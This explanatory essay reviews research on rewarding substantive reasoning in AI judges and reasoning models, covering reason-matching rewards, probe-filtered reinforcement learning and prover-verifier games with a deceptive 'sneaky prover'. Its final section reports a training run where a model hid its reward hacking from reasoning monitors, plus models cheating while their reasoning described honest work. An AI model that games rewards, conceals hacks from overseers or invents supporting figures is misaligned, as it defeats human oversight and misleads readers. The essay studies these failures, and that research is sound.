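Many reward models now write out reasons before giving a verdict. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary training can make those reasons emptier. They trained Qwen models to predict which of two answers people had preferred, and rewarded only the verdict. One-sided praise, which commends one answer without comparing it with the other, rose from about 18% of the judge's reasons before training to 62% afterwards. Reasons that were purely about style or too vague to check also became more common.

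The reward encourages generic reasons, because "Response B is more detailed" earns as much as an exact account of the error in response A and is easier to write.

One of their examples compares two OpenAI models judging a pair of responses to a user who had asked for advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. Both models correctly preferred response B. The stronger model, o3, noticed that response A never named the game and went over the limit. The weaker, o3-mini, praised B for its emoji and for saying that its ads were "Under 100 Characters", which it apparently accepted without counting.

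To reward better reasons, Wang and colleagues used a dataset in which experts had explained their preferences. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points and removed the generic ones. During training, another model matched the judge's reasons to these points one to one, so a single broad reason couldn't count several times. The judge's score was

reason score = (sum of the precision at each matching reason) / (number of expert points)

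Suppose the experts made four points, and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them. Precision is 1/1 at the first match and 2/3 at the second, so the score is (1 + 0.67) / 4 = 0.42. If the matching reasons came fourth and fifth, the score would be (0.25 + 0.40) / 4 = 0.16. The judge received this score if its verdict was right and zero if it was wrong.

| Measure | Before training | Rewarding verdicts only | Rewarding verdicts and reasons |
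|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons that were one-sided praise | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |
| Expert points matched, familiar kinds of task | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| Expert points matched, creative writing | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |

Verdicts also became more accurate. On JudgeBench, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning, the larger judge's accuracy was 82.0% when the researchers rewarded both and 75.7% when they rewarded only verdicts.

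The results on creative writing are less impressive, with the trained judge at 25.3%, barely better than the untrained model's 23.9%. Wang and colleagues present them as evidence that the method carries over to a new area. The method did prevent the decline that verdict-only training causes, but it didn't make the judge much better at finding what experts would notice.

Rewarding the reasons alone failed. The judge gave verdicts that were inconsistent with its own reasoning, since nothing depended on the verdict.

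The researchers then used the two judges to train chatbots. The chatbot trained with the better-reasoned judge scored 69.1% on creative writing, compared with 62.0% for the other. On hard prompts the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping margins of error. An AI judge scores this benchmark, so these results don't show whether the chatbot's arguments were better supported.

Matching the experts is also an imperfect measure of a good reason, because a sound point that the experts missed gets no credit. In mathematics, where flaws are easier to confirm, developers can check the criticism itself. Wang and colleagues cite DeepSeekMath-V2, a 2025 system in which a "meta-verifier" penalises invented flaws. This approach also seems promising for arguments that have no formal proof, if anyone can build a reliable meta-verifier for them.

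### Withholding reward from reasoning after the answer

A reasoning model has a similar incentive problem when its reward depends only on the final answer, because it loses nothing by writing on after it has found one. Zhao and colleagues dealt with this by training a model on its own shortened chains. Parekh and Goyal instead change the reward. Their method, ProFIL (probe-filtered reinforcement learning), works like this:

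1. Before training, the researchers use forced answering to label the post-commitment steps in the original model's chains.
2. They train an activation probe to recognise such steps, then freeze the probe.
3. During reinforcement learning, the model writes eight solutions to each problem. A frozen copy of the original model processes the same text, and the probe estimates how likely each step is to be post-commitment.
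4. If the average estimate is too high, the solution earns no reward even if its answer is right.

The probe reads the frozen copy so that the model in training can't evade the probe by changing its own activations, though it can still do so by changing the text.

Suppose four of the eight solutions are right, and the probe flags two of those four as padded. Ordinary training scores each solution by how many standard deviations its reward is from the group's average, so right solutions get +1 and wrong ones get −1. With ProFIL, only the two unpadded right solutions keep their reward. They get about +1.7, the wrong ones get about −0.6, and the padded ones get 0. The model therefore moves towards the unpadded right solutions and learns nothing directly from the padded ones. A wrong solution that the probe flags also gets 0, so it is not penalised.

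Parekh and Goyal compared ProFIL with ordinary training and with a small penalty for every character. These are the results on 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench:

| Training | Solutions flagged by the probe | Accuracy of the final model | Average length of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.7% | 21.4% | 12,382 characters |
| Length penalty | 37.4% | 22.9% | 11,349 characters |
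| ProFIL | 7.6% | 18.3% | 11,875 characters |

The length penalty produced the shortest reasoning and the most flagged solutions. This may be because it rewards any cut equally, so the model can drop useful work and keep the restatement. In one example, chosen for its contrast, the model trained with the penalty wrote half as much as the ordinary one but repeated itself and introduced a bug. The increase in flagged solutions from 26.7% to 37.4% is only about 1.9 times its standard error, and each figure comes from a single training run. The results show that shortening alone didn't help, but not that it reliably makes padding worse.

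Parekh and Goyal report reductions of 11% to 100% across four kinds of task, but nearly all the strong evidence comes from LiveCodeBench. The 100% reduction was from three flagged solutions to none on 500 grade-school mathematics problems. On 500 general-knowledge questions, the number fell from eight to four, and on tasks using software tools the reduction was within the margins of error.

ProFIL's effect on accuracy is unclear. The paper's main table lists an improvement on LiveCodeBench from 30% to 37%, but these are the best scores each model reached at any point in training, with answers sampled at random. The final models, using their most likely output, solved 28 problems after ordinary training and 24 after ProFIL. A difference of four problems doesn't show that ProFIL hurts accuracy, but it isn't evidence of a benefit either.

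The probe that shaped the training also measured the result, so the model may have learned to write text that is just as padded but that the probe doesn't flag. Parekh and Goyal tested this in several ways. GPT-4.1, which didn't see the probe's scores, rated 49% of the ordinary model's LiveCodeBench solutions as faithful and 73% of ProFIL's. Another AI judge compared pairs of solutions and found the ordinary model's more padded 71% of the time on grade-school mathematics but only 57% on LiveCodeBench, where chance would give 50%. The side-by-side comparison is therefore least convincing on LiveCodeBench, the task where the probe's scores fell most clearly.

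They also labelled new LiveCodeBench solutions by forced answering, and the frozen probe still separated padded from unpadded solutions perfectly. This is good evidence against evasion, though oddly the probe did worse on held-out solutions from the original model, where it scored 0.928 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

Of the ordinary model's flagged solutions, 72% had a heading such as "Approach" or "Explanation" under which the model went through a finished solution again, while none of ProFIL's solutions did.

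Even if all of this improvement is real, ProFIL mostly removes repetition, and repetition doesn't make an argument empty. The probe also doesn't test whether the remaining steps are sound.

### Rewarding steps that a weaker model can check

A *prover-verifier game* deals more directly with the argument the reader sees. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI ran one on grade-school mathematics (*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, 2024). They first trained a model only to get right answers. It became accurate but began to solve each problem in several ways at once, and later its text was largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution, became slower and less accurate at telling whether its solutions were right.

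The game has three players. The *verifier* is a small model that judges whether solutions are correct. The *helpful prover*, a large model, earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts. The *sneaky prover*, the same large model with a different prompt, earns reward for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. In each round, the verifier trains to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, including solutions from the provers of earlier rounds.

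Ideally, the verifier accepts every solution by the helpful prover, all of which are right (*completeness*), and no sneaky prover can get a wrong solution accepted (*soundness*). Kirchner and colleagues prove that a certain equilibrium of the game exists exactly when both properties hold, though real models only approximate it.

The game should discourage empty justifications. Suppose the verifier tends to accept lines like "Clearly, the total is 40". The sneaky prover can write such a line for a wrong total as easily as the helpful prover can for a right one. After training on enough of these wrong solutions, the verifier should learn to ignore such lines. The helpful prover then does better by writing out the addition, which is harder to fake.

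The sneaky solutions changed roughly as this account predicts, moving from irrelevant or empty steps towards mistaken ones. Early solutions often had several obvious mistakes and steps that didn't follow, while later ones tended to have a single subtle flaw, such as turning a sentence of the problem into the wrong equation.

The benefits also carried over to people, although the game used no human ratings. Over the rounds, contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. They also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors, but that result comes from a pilot study that the researchers say had design flaws.

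The game worked when the verifier had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's training compute. When it had used a ten-thousandth, training was unstable and the provers were weak. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it stopped becoming more robust and the solutions were hard for people to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier that closely resembles it.

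They also tried a stricter reward, which gave a fixed penalty to the helpful prover for a wrong answer and to the sneaky prover for a right one. It worked less well. They suspect that the two provers quickly settled into different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning what makes a solution correct. Differences in style could mislead a judge trained on LMCA in the same way.

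The model trained to write checkable solutions was less accurate, a loss the researchers call the *legibility tax*. This helpful prover's accuracy was about 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained only on right answers.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, try to avoid this tax by training a *solver* to get right answers, then freezing it and training a *translator* to rewrite its solutions for the verifier without changing the answers. A sneaky translator argues for wrong answers. On a grade-school mathematics test, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a single prover trained by a method like Kirchner and colleagues'.

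The comparison probably exaggerates the advantage. The single prover had to write its proof without reasoning first, and Kim and Lee acknowledge this may be another main cause of its low score. They used small, old models and didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. The outputs generally became shorter and more structured, but a change of style alone would look the same.

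Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it gives the solver's answer, even if it doesn't reflect how the solver reached that answer. The reader therefore gets an explanation that another model wrote afterwards, which is fine for someone who only wants to check the argument. But the solver is wrong 43% of the time, and the translator must then defend a wrong answer. The training reward reduces the risk of misleading readers by penalising the translator for being highly convincing in these cases, which is possible only because the researchers know the right answers.

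Both games need those answers to assign the reward for being right and convincing, and to train the verifier to reject the right proofs. Expert ratings might replace them for a philosophical argument or a policy recommendation, but the provers would then be rewarded for satisfying something like the LMCA judge, even where it misjudges arguments.

### When only the wording changes

A model rewarded for better-looking reasons can earn the reward by changing only how it writes. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google saw a version of this by accident. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts, a form of reward hacking, also applied to the model's written reasoning.

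The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was cheating much less. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, the hacks it didn't mention roughly quadrupled, while those it mentioned fell by only about a tenth.

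This was a small run that didn't feed into any production model. But in a comparable run where the penalty didn't reach the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. The penalty is therefore probably why the model in the first run stopped mentioning it. Google uses the example to explain why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

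Keeping the reasoning out of the reward may not be enough. In the toy experiments of *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, researchers penalised a model for mentioning in its final output that it had cheated, and it stopped mentioning this in its chain of thought too. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes models that learned to cheat while their reasoning described actually solving the problem, when training included a common penalty for drifting too far from the original model's behaviour. Such a penalty may keep the reasoning looking normal while the model learns to do something else.

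Training against empty arguments could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose a judge learns to reject "Sunday opening would be a forward-looking step", and developers train a chatbot to satisfy that judge. The chatbot might look for a real reason, or it might make up a figure, such as "62% of residents cannot visit on weekdays". The made-up reason is specific and relevant, so the argument is no longer empty, but it is now mistaken, and a judge without access to the library's records cannot tell.

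A good test of this training would use cases where no supporting reason exists, such as the 30 trade secret cases in which Zhang and colleagues' models should have declined to argue. A model that has learned to require support should decline more often in such cases, but one that has learned only what support looks like will keep arguing, probably more convincingly than before.
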